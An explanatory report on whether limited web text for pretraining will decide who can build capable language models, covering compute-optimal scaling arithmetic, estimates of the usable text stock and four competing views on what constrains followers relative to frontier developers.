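# Will the supply of training text limit who can build capable AI models?

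## How text and computing power combine to train a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. To build one, a developer passes an enormous body of human writing, most of it from the public web, through a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve the predictions. This takes very large amounts of both text and computing power, but computing power has grown much faster. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite growth of 4× a year for training computation and 1.03× a year for web text. This gap raises the worry that developers will run short of text, and the question of whether a shortage, or unequal access to the text that exists, will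 decide who can build a capable model.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts a token at about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

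Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive, and teaches the model to predict the next token of a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful through further training on examples, human ratings or tasks. Most of the text is used in pretraining. Meta pretrained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, while the post-training data included some 25 million model-written examples, which amount to far less text.

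The unit for the cost of training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. It is a total for the whole run, in the way that litres of fuel are a total for a journey, and should not be confused with a computer's speed. A simple approximation connects it to the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that pass through the model in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the factor is 6 because each token requires about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four more on the way back, when the training program works out how to change each parameter.

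Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", networks that use only some of their parameters on any one token. For these models, N is the number of parameters used per token, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, close to the 3.4×10^24 listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

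### How much text a given budget calls for

A developer usually knows in advance how much computation it can use, because that follows from the number of chips and the weeks available. Under the 6ND rule, this amount fixes the product of N and D but not their individual values, so the developer can use the same computation to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that developers should use most of any additional computing power to make models larger. They estimated that with ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. The field followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

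In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training text for a given amount of computing. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, and used each budget to train models of many sizes. They then measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. Plotted against model size, the losses at each budget formed a U, with the best size at the bottom. Smaller models lacked capacity, and larger ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. All three methods led to nearly the same conclusion, that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. This work produced the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

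They then tested this at full scale with Chinchilla, which had the same computing budget as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The disagreement with Kaplan's group came partly from the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which adjustments to the model shrink as training goes on. The earlier experiments used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

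The same paper also describes the loss with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never completely predictable. The next term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the amount of training text grows. A larger model does not reduce the last term, so a shortage of text limits how far the error can fall.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals around the formula's fitted values, though van Duijn and colleagues report that later work has reproduced the main result. They treat the number 20 as a calibration against real training runs because it does not follow directly from the fitted formula. The number also comes from dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, so it applies only loosely to mixture-of-experts models.

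With the rule in hand, the text that a budget calls for takes two lines of algebra. Compute-optimal training means D = 20N, or N = D/20. Put that into C = 6ND and the result is C = 6D²/20, so

D = √(20 × C / 6)

For a training run of 6×10^24 FLOP, multiplying the compute by 20 and dividing by 6 gives 2×10^25. The square root is about 4.5 trillion tokens, for a model of about 224 billion parameters. This token count falls between two entries in the table that Hoffmann and colleagues published, which lists 3.7 trillion tokens at 3.85×10^24 FLOP and 5.9 trillion at 9.9×10^24.

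The other case is a run of 5×10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI used about that much computing power to train Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The formula gives about 41 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters. So 83 times as much computing power calls for about nine times as much text.

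The 41 trillion figure is rough. It extrapolates from experiments that were over a hundred thousand times smaller, with Chinchilla as the only large test in between. The Grok 4 estimate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI based it largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The formula also assumes that the entire budget goes into pretraining, which is less and less true. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have been putting a lot of computing power into improving models that have already gone through pretraining. If half of a 5×10^26 budget were used for that, the text requirement would fall to about 29 trillion tokens.

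### Why developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

The compute-optimal rule gives the best model for a training budget but leaves out the computation needed to run the model afterwards. A finished model takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so running a popular model can easily take more computation than training it. By the 6ND rule, the two amounts are equal once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as the developer did in training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (January 2024) adds the computation for running the model to the formula and finds that heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer. In its experiments, quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio tested. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that the saving from a smaller model multiplies when a developer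 runs it many times on the same question.

Overtraining means training a model on more text per parameter than is compute-optimal. It does not harm the model, and it is now routine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training text to active parameters, in models whose parameters anyone can download, has grown 3.1× a year since 2022. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 15 to 16 trillion tokens each, or about 1,900, 214 and 39 tokens per parameter. The largest is the closest to the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. Villalobos and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, with models near the frontier overtrained less because overtraining is expensive.

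(Figures for overtraining come in two units that are easy to mix up. Llama 2 7B trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is 14 times the recommended ratio. *Test-Time Scaling* gives it as 290 times.)

Overtraining at a fixed computing budget raises the demand for text by a smaller factor than it raises the ratio of tokens to parameters. If r is that ratio, the same algebra as before gives D = √(r × C / 6). Multiplying the ratio by five therefore multiplies the text needed by √5, or about 2.2, and shrinks the model by the same factor.

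| Training budget | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6×10^24 FLOP | 20 | 224 billion | 4.5 trillion |
| 6×10^24 FLOP | 100 | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 100 | 0.9 trillion | 91 trillion |

Real models trained with close to the smaller computing budget used more than 100 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI lists Llama 3.3 70B at 6.9×10^24 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 7.8×10^24 FLOP and 18 trillion tokens. Both used more than three times as much text as a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would have needed for the same computing power.

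### Who meets a shortage first

A frontier model is at or near the highest capability of its time, so the computing power used to train one keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 of 2025. In this report, a mid-tier model is a general model trained with about 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a mid-tier run needs between 1.8 and 5.8 trillion tokens, and developers have already assembled several times that. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of the computing budget. If pretraining budgets keep quadrupling each year, the text for the largest runs must therefore double each year, while the web grows by 3%. The main estimate, by Villalobos and colleagues, is that the stock holds hundreds of trillions of usable tokens. Whatever its actual size, the developers with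 the most computing power will use it up first.

A mid-tier builder who overtrains heavily may also want 15 or 20 trillion tokens, but with less text it can use the same computing power to train a larger model that is about as good, though more expensive to run. A frontier builder already near 20 tokens per parameter has much less room to do this. Suppose a company had 5×10^26 FLOP and only 15 trillion tokens, each used once. To use all its computing power, it would have to train a model of 5.6 trillion parameters, with fewer than three tokens per parameter, a ratio similar to GPT-3's. With the fitted values from Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss would be the same as for a run of about 2×10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. About 60% of the computing power would be wasted, and the model would cost over four times as much to run as the one from the smaller run. The fitted values are unreliable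 this far from the experiments, so the percentage is only an illustration. But in this formula a text shortage gradually makes computing power less productive, and there is no point at which training stops working.

### Three ways to have a capable model

These calculations apply to training a model from scratch, where the builder gathers the text, pays for the computation and decides what goes into the model. A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Epoch AI estimates about $490 million for Grok 4). Anyone who wants to build a capable model this way needs both text and computing power.

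Adapting an existing model takes far less text and computing power than training one from scratch. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, sometimes under a licence that forbids or otherwise restricts commercial use. A fully open model also has public training data and code, so others can inspect the text and reuse it for training. To adapt a downloaded model, a developer often leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In a common method, LoRA, the change to each large table of parameters is the product of two thin tables. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 and thin tables 16 numbers wide, the developer trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite evidence that a larger starting model improves the result more than extra adaptation data does. Developers who adapt models therefore depend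 mostly on what others choose to release. Recent releases have been good. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's index of capability.

Most users do neither and pay for access instead, sending requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. A hospital or a small firm can use a frontier model this way soon after its release, without any training text or training budget. But the owner keeps the parameters, and so controls the price, the permitted uses and how long the model stays available.

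## Four views on what limits who can build

More organisations may train capable models from scratch, or they may have to adapt and rent the models of a few, depending on which input is hardest to get. There are four main views. On the shortage view, the leaders run out of text first and the followers catch up. On the access view, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for the remaining data. On the computing view, chips are the deciding input, because computation can make up for missing text. On the diffusion view, followers gain capability after a delay, whatever the constraint is.

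The views differ most clearly over the capability lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a given follower reaching it. Few people defend any of these arguments in full, and most have argued for just one step, often while discussing something else.

### Text runs short for the leaders first

On this view, the developers with the most computing power will use up the training text first. After that, extra computing power helps them less, while smaller developers still have unused text, so they keep improving at the old rate and catch up.

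The loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose again that a leader has 5×10^26 FLOP and only 15 trillion tokens, and that a follower has a tenth of the computing power. At 20 tokens per parameter the follower needs about 13 trillion tokens, so it doesn't meet the shortage at all. With the published fitted values, the leader's loss is 0.024 lower than the follower's. With unlimited text it would have been 0.037 lower, so the shortage removes about a third of the lead. If both developers then get ten times the computing power but no more text, the lead falls to 0.010, compared with 0.026 if text were unlimited. (As before, the figures are only an illustration. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in what a model can do.)

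The premise that text is running out has well-known supporters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine learning conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data" because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. *The Data Wall is Important*, a forum essay, makes the same point against people who extend the trend line of past progress, warning that "one of the determinants of that line is running out". *AI summer, data winter*, a commentary on Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that the 2026 edition describes concern about peak data and that some projections say text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

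Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reprints the report's twelve takeaways. The panel says that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier is moving toward reasoning and the computation that models use while answering. This supports the premise only in part, because the panel names computing power as a constraint alongside data. The panel also describes frontier development as concentrated among a few American and Chinese actors, and its takeaways do not include a prediction that followers will catch up.

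The changes the panel expects in the next phase could help either side. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) lists them as smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Smaller models are cheaper to train and run, which helps followers. More time to reason raises the computation needed for every answer, which helps companies with many chips. Forecasts that scaling is near its end also warrant some caution. The notice for a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, includes among its topics why the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling would go (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026).

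The conclusion, that followers catch up because text runs short, is much harder to find in print. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, come closest. They argue that when performance on a task approaches a ceiling, leaders gain little from further improvements in efficiency while smaller developers go on improving, so the lead slowly disappears. One of their examples is handwritten digit recognition, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. But they were writing about tasks that are nearly solved, and did not apply the argument to a shortage of web text. They also point out that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance because its model is built into products that people already use.

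I think the weak point of the shortage view is the assumption that leading developers have no other good use for their computing power.

If longer reasoning or data from outside the web improves models nearly as much as more web text did, the leading developers can switch to either and stay ahead.

### Access to data becomes the barrier

On the access view, the same shortage of free text would have the opposite effect and protect the leading companies. Once every serious developer has trained on the same web, further improvement has to come from something else, such as licensed archives, records of how people use a product, problems and answers written by paid experts, or a secret method for learning more from the same text. Rich companies can pay for the archives and the experts, already have the users, and employ many of the people who invent the methods.

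Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the results of different companies to diverge because getting past the "data wall" would take new algorithmic ideas that only some of them would find. He made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of June 2024 that forecast very fast progress. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes him calling the wall "a potentially important source of variance".

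Pilz and colleagues explain why such ideas may spread slowly. Large developers can afford big teams and attract top researchers, so they often make the advances first, and they have become reluctant to publish them. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues also write that a concentration of high-quality data in one company's hands could considerably shift the competitive advantage. Their paper can therefore be cited for both the shortage view and the access view.

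Competition authorities have treated the question as one of market power. In a joint statement in July 2024, the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission listed specialised chips, computing power, data at scale and expertise as inputs that a few companies might come to control. They described this as a risk to watch for and did not forecast that data would matter more than the other inputs.

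Larger companies have an advantage in buying data because the cost is mostly fixed. A developer pays once for a licence or a set of expert-written problems, however many customers it later serves, so a company with a hundred times the revenue can spend a hundred times as much for the same share of its income. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the fully open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, mentions Anthropic's "billion dollar budgets" for data in a July 2026 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He describes the Chinese data industry as far behind. A billion dollars is about twice what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4, though a data budget of that size presumably covers many models.

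Lambert (2026) doubts that spending on data makes much difference. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, he lists data purchases and user data among several advantages that have given the leading American companies only "relatively fine margins" over open models.

As with the shortage view, the full argument has to be pieced together from several sources. Aschenbrenner was concerned with know-how, and the authorities were concerned with control over inputs. Neither concern shows that followers cannot get the data. A publisher that licenses its archive to one developer can also license it to others. Data will be a lasting barrier only if followers cannot afford it, the deals are exclusive, or only a company with many users can collect it.

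### Computing power decides

The computing view rests on two premises. The first is that developers can make up for missing text with more computation. They can train on the same text several times, train a larger model on it, or have a model write new text, known as synthetic text. They can also train the model in training environments, which are tasks where success is checked automatically. The second premise is that nothing makes up for a large deficit in computing power. If both are true, a text shortage only increases the computing power developers need, and the companies with the most chips stay ahead.

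Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) is the fullest defence of the second premise. It starts with Anthropic's spending on computing power, which in 2025 was over ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To keep up, a developer in their position has to get much more out of each FLOP. Epoch AI points out that a more efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company much more than the richer one. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

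Epoch AI then goes through three ways in which a company short of computing power might gain on its rivals:

- It could invent better methods. Scarcity does push such companies to be inventive, and DeepSeek has produced notable advances. But testing ideas takes computing power too (AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments), and the richer companies pay more for researchers. Some inventions, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also bring larger gains at larger scale.
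- It could copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a copier still has to do its own training run, which might take three months, and the leaders move on in the meantime. They can also copy in return, which is especially easy when the poorer company publishes its models.
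- It could train on the outputs of the leaders' models, a form of distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most promising of the three and guesses that it narrows the gap several times over, but not tenfold.

In the essay, Epoch AI concludes that "compute is the biggest factor for which companies can compete at the capabilities frontier". It describes its evidence as limited and does not rule out that a large algorithmic breakthrough could change this. It also says that companies with more chips can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, so the leaders' advantage in capabilities could grow even if their advantage in computing stayed the same.

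None of this shows that computation can replace text, the premise that matters most here, so support for it has to come from other research. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that electricity and chip production would limit the largest training runs of 2030 sooner than data would, partly because they counted images, video and repeated text as well as new text. Kim and colleagues studied how best to train models when computing power is plentiful and the amount of text is fixed. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining, although better data quality and post-training look promising.

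The essay is also about competition at the frontier. A company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power may be unable to match them but still able to build a very capable model. Epoch AI itself suggests that Chinese developers might aim for a different combination of capability and low price.

### Capability spreads whatever the constraint

On the diffusion view, what limits the leaders matters less, because followers can reach the same level of capability later for less money. Improvements in chips and training methods lower the cost of any given level of capability. Researchers spread methods by changing jobs and publishing papers. Some developers release their models' parameters, and others sell access to models whose outputs a competitor can train on. These routes work whether a leader got ahead through text, private data or chips.

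Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs let more developers build AI models with existing capabilities. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing power, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. But better chips and methods also let the biggest spenders achieve more, so in the paper's model the leaders can stay ahead permanently even as older capabilities spread.

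Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from Ai2, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI's AI Index reports comparable results on several benchmarks. These are selected tests, so the results don't show that the smaller model is as capable in general.

Lambert has made the most specific forecasts. In February 2026 he thought that by far the most likely outcome was for the best open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He was surprised that the gap had not grown, since the leading American labs had so much more money, and suggested that the scaling laws might explain why. If each tenfold increase in computing power brings roughly the same gain, even a very large advantage in resources produces only a modest advantage in performance.

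By July Lambert had shortened his estimate of the lag to perhaps three to five months because of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He thought distillation from American models had contributed relatively little to K3, and he gave more weight to good engineering and to the fact that catching up costs less than inventing the next approach. Moonshot claims that changes to architecture, data and training made K3 use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model, K2.

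He also thinks diffusion could slow the leaders down. Strong open-weight models force closed developers to charge less, which leaves them less profit to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund the next model. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, and Interconnects quotes him with approval.

This argument has limits. Lambert suspects that public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, and he notes that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He expected open models to stay close behind particularly in coding, because so much code is public and a computer can check whether a program works. That reason depends on public data, so it would not apply to fields where the useful records are private. Companies can also stop releasing their models' parameters. Epoch AI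 gives the example of Meta, which appeared to be moving away from open models after its chief executive published a defence of them in 2024.

### What each view implies

Lambert and Epoch AI have said something explicit about the lag. Most of the other entries in this table are inferences from the arguments.

| View | Capability lag | Who builds from scratch | Price of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
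| Shortage | Shrinks once the leaders have used up the public text | More developers, many of them close to the frontier | Rises, but little new text comes onto the market |
| Access | Grows | Fewer developers, mainly those with money or many users | Rises, and exclusive deals become common |
| Computing | Follows the gap in computing power | Whoever can pay for enough chips | Limited by the cost of the computation that can replace text |
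| Diffusion | Stays within months | Few at the frontier, while many others adapt released models | Falls for capabilities that several models already have |

Data prices can help test these views because each view implies a different reason for prices to change. A developer will not pay two million dollars for an archive if a million dollars of extra computation would bring the same improvement, so high and rising prices for ordinary text would count against the computing view. Such prices would fit both the shortage view and the access view. Those two can be distinguished by whether higher prices greatly increase the supply of useful data. If they do, the leaders can buy their way past the shortage; otherwise, the leaders are stuck and the followers gain.

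A steady lag is less informative, since it fits both the computing view and the diffusion view. Epoch AI thinks the computing gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much so far, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. If the leaders' advantage in computing power grows a lot, the lag should also grow under the computing view, but stay about the same under the diffusion view.

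The number of builders could fall even if capable models spread widely. Lambert observes that only the most successful open models find many users, and he expects this to push small and mid-sized developers into a niche or a different business. An organisation that can download a good model also has less reason to train its own. The number of developers who train from scratch would then understate how many organisations have a capable model.

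### The facts in dispute

The views can each be right about a different kind of builder. A university that wants a mid-tier model may lack chips while text is plentiful, and a frontier company may have the chips and lack the text. Which view fits which builder depends on these questions:

- How much usable text exists, and when will the largest training runs need all of it? The shortage view and the access view both depend on this happening soon.
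- How much can a developer gain by repeating text or having models write more of it? Large gains would support the computing view and remove most of the reason for expecting a shortage to help followers.
- Can a follower legally use the data it needs, at a price it can afford? The access view fails if licences are cheap and open to everyone.
- How much do private records, user data and expert-written tasks improve a model beyond what public text can do? Lambert's "fine margins" and Anthropic's reported spending point in different directions.
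- How much computing power can universities and public institutions get, and is it enough for a mid-tier model? If it isn't, more text will not help them.
- How fast do capabilities pass from leaders to followers, and could the leaders stop this by keeping their best models private? The diffusion view is much weaker if followers depend on the leaders' permission.
- Will the gap in computing power between leaders and followers grow faster than efficiency improves? A follower's own progress can bring today's frontier within reach by 2030 and still leave it further behind the frontier of that year.

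## How much usable text exists, and when training runs will need all of it

The best-known forecast of when AI developers will run out of text comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who made it in 2022 and revised it in 2024. They estimated how much human-written text the public web holds and how much of it is good enough for training. They then projected the growth of the largest training sets to estimate when one would need all the usable text, and their median estimate was 2028.

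### How much text is on the web

Nobody has a full list of the web's pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many are in Google's search index. They took 100 words, from common to rare, measured the share of pages containing each word in a large sample of the web, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied by word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

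The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, not counting the code that controls its layout, and four bytes make roughly one token. That gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes × ¼ token per byte ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation that drew each input from its own range. The ranges lean towards more text, which probably explains the difference. (The index could be almost five times as large as the central figure, but at the low end it is only two and a half times smaller.)

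They also made a lower and a higher estimate:

| Text counted | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

The Common Crawl figure is consistent with the same calculation for 75 billion pages, the number of distinct addresses in the archive. The estimate for the whole web uses a different method. It starts from the user statistics of large platforms, which suggest that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. It then scales this amount to the number of internet users in each other year and adds up the years. Much of the total is on private platforms that outside developers cannot use, so it is an upper limit on usable text.

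The page count is the least certain input. Villalobos and colleagues took their result counts from Google's interface for programmers. The ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words, so using it would roughly halve the estimate.

New writing adds little to the stock of text each year. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because new pages replace dead ones (between 2% and 16% of links break each year) or because Google limits the index. Villalobos and colleagues assume the stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 88 trillion tokens, which is about a sixth of the text on the indexed web. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

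### How much of it is worth training on

Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web, because duplicates and poor text don't improve a model. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, researchers used ordinary filters to cut part of Common Crawl to 20% of its size, then got the best model by discarding half of the remainder. Adding the discarded text back appeared no better than repeating the best tenth. From this and a similar study, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to use.

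A model can learn more from a second or third reading of the same text, though each reading adds less than the one before. Villalobos and colleagues therefore assumed that repetition could make the text worth up to five times as much as a single reading. They define the effective stock as the amount of public text, excluding low-quality text and counting useful repetition. In the paper, they estimate it at about 400 trillion tokens. In their summary of the work, they give about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

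Most of the effective stock comes from counting the same text more than once. If 20% of the indexed web is usable, which is about the middle of the range, it contains about 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text. A developer would have to train on all of it three or four times to reach 300 or 400 trillion.

The same 20% cut leaves only about 26 trillion distinct tokens in Common Crawl, or between 13 and 52 trillion over the whole range. This matters for smaller builders because most open training sets come from Common Crawl. A developer needs its own crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) to reach the rest of the indexed web, and search companies already have one.

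The usable share also depends on how a developer filters. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model from Zhipu AI, describes a classifier that finds pages with rare factual knowledge among text of middling or low quality. Zhipu also collected 28% more distinct code than before, partly from newer copies of public code sites. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium built with funding from the German government. The consortium had large collections of medium-quality English web pages but used none of them, and instead repeated the best text, generally two to six times. So a developer can run short of text it wants to use long before it has used every page that might help.

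### When the largest runs would need it all

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by fitting a trend to the training set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The sets grew by about 2.4× a year (95% interval roughly 1.9× to 3×), and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, about the size of the effective stock.

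They gave equal weight to a second projection, which starts from forecasts of computing power and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. It closely follows the first until about 2030 and then slows, because electricity, chip production and money limit how large training runs can become. In the combined forecast, the median year in which a training run needs the whole stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5×10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for training Grok 4.

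If developers overtrain, using five times as many tokens per parameter, the largest run would use up the stock sooner, in 2027, at about 6×10^27 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues also built a simple model of revenues and costs in which developers might find it profitable to overtrain by a factor of 100. That much overtraining would have used up the stock in 2025.

Errors in the estimate of the stock have little effect on the date of the shortage. If demand grows 2.4× a year, doubling the stock delays the shortage by less than ten months. The sixteenfold difference between the bottom and top of the interval for the indexed web changes the date by about three years. Slower growth in demand matters much more. If the largest training sets grew 1.5× a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would not reach 330 trillion until late 2032 or 2033.

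The group has already revised its forecast once, mostly because developers turned out to be able to use more of the existing text. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could be better than curated collections, so the group made its estimate about five times larger. It also multiplied the estimate by another two to five because of evidence that models can learn from repeated text.

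Once a training run used the whole stock of text, a developer could still improve its model by making it larger. Villalobos and colleagues apply the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to a stock of 300 trillion tokens, and calculate that the gain could match what up to 100 times more computing power would normally bring. After that, making the model larger would bring almost no further improvement. Villalobos and colleagues expect synthetic text and other methods to overcome the shortage, though their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

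### Comparing the forecast with recent models

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Starting from that figure instead of 10 trillion and growing 2.4× a year, the largest training sets should have reached 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026.

Several developers publish the number of tokens they trained their models on. The figures below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025), *Motif 3* (2026), the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and Droste and colleagues. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives Moonshot's figure for the additional training that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the counts for two fully open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

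| Model | Year | Tokens used in training (trillions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 30.5 (15.5 for K2, then 15 that include images and other media) |
| Soofi S | 2026 | 26.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 |
| Mellum2 | 2026 | 10.6 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 6.1 |

The largest figure for 2026, 33 trillion, is well under half of the projected 86 trillion and far below the 58 trillion projected from the lower starting point.

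This comparison should include repeated text, because the effective stock counts repetition, but exclude synthetic text, because the stock contains only human writing. Droste and colleagues, who give the most detailed breakdown, collected 16.35 trillion tokens for the first and longest phase of training. Repeats brought the total to 23.05 trillion, of which they used about 20 trillion. But the 16.35 trillion includes web pages rephrased by a model, model-written questions and answers, and machine translations. That phase therefore contained less than 16 trillion tokens of distinct human text, although the model is listed at 26.7 trillion tokens.

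The share of human-written text is harder to judge for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens. It trained the smaller version on 32 trillion and the larger on 33 trillion, so it seems to have gone through the collection about once. It doesn't say how much of the text is synthetic or repeated, and The Decoder notes that it doesn't name its datasets or the sources of any licences. Mellum2 and Motif 3 also used some synthetic text, and excluding it would put them even further below the forecast.

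(Token counts are not fully comparable between models. Motif 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can put several words into one token, so its 12.5 trillion tokens contain more text than the same number from a tokenizer that splits text more finely.)

These figures don't refute the forecast, which concerns the largest training runs, because many of the companies behind those runs don't publish token counts. By the earlier arithmetic, a run the size of Grok 4 would need 41 to 91 trillion tokens, so some frontier companies may be close to the projected amount. Growth looks slower among developers that do publish their counts. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 times as many for V4 about a year and a half later, an increase of perhaps 1.7× or 1.8× a year. If its training sets kept growing at that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around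 2030.

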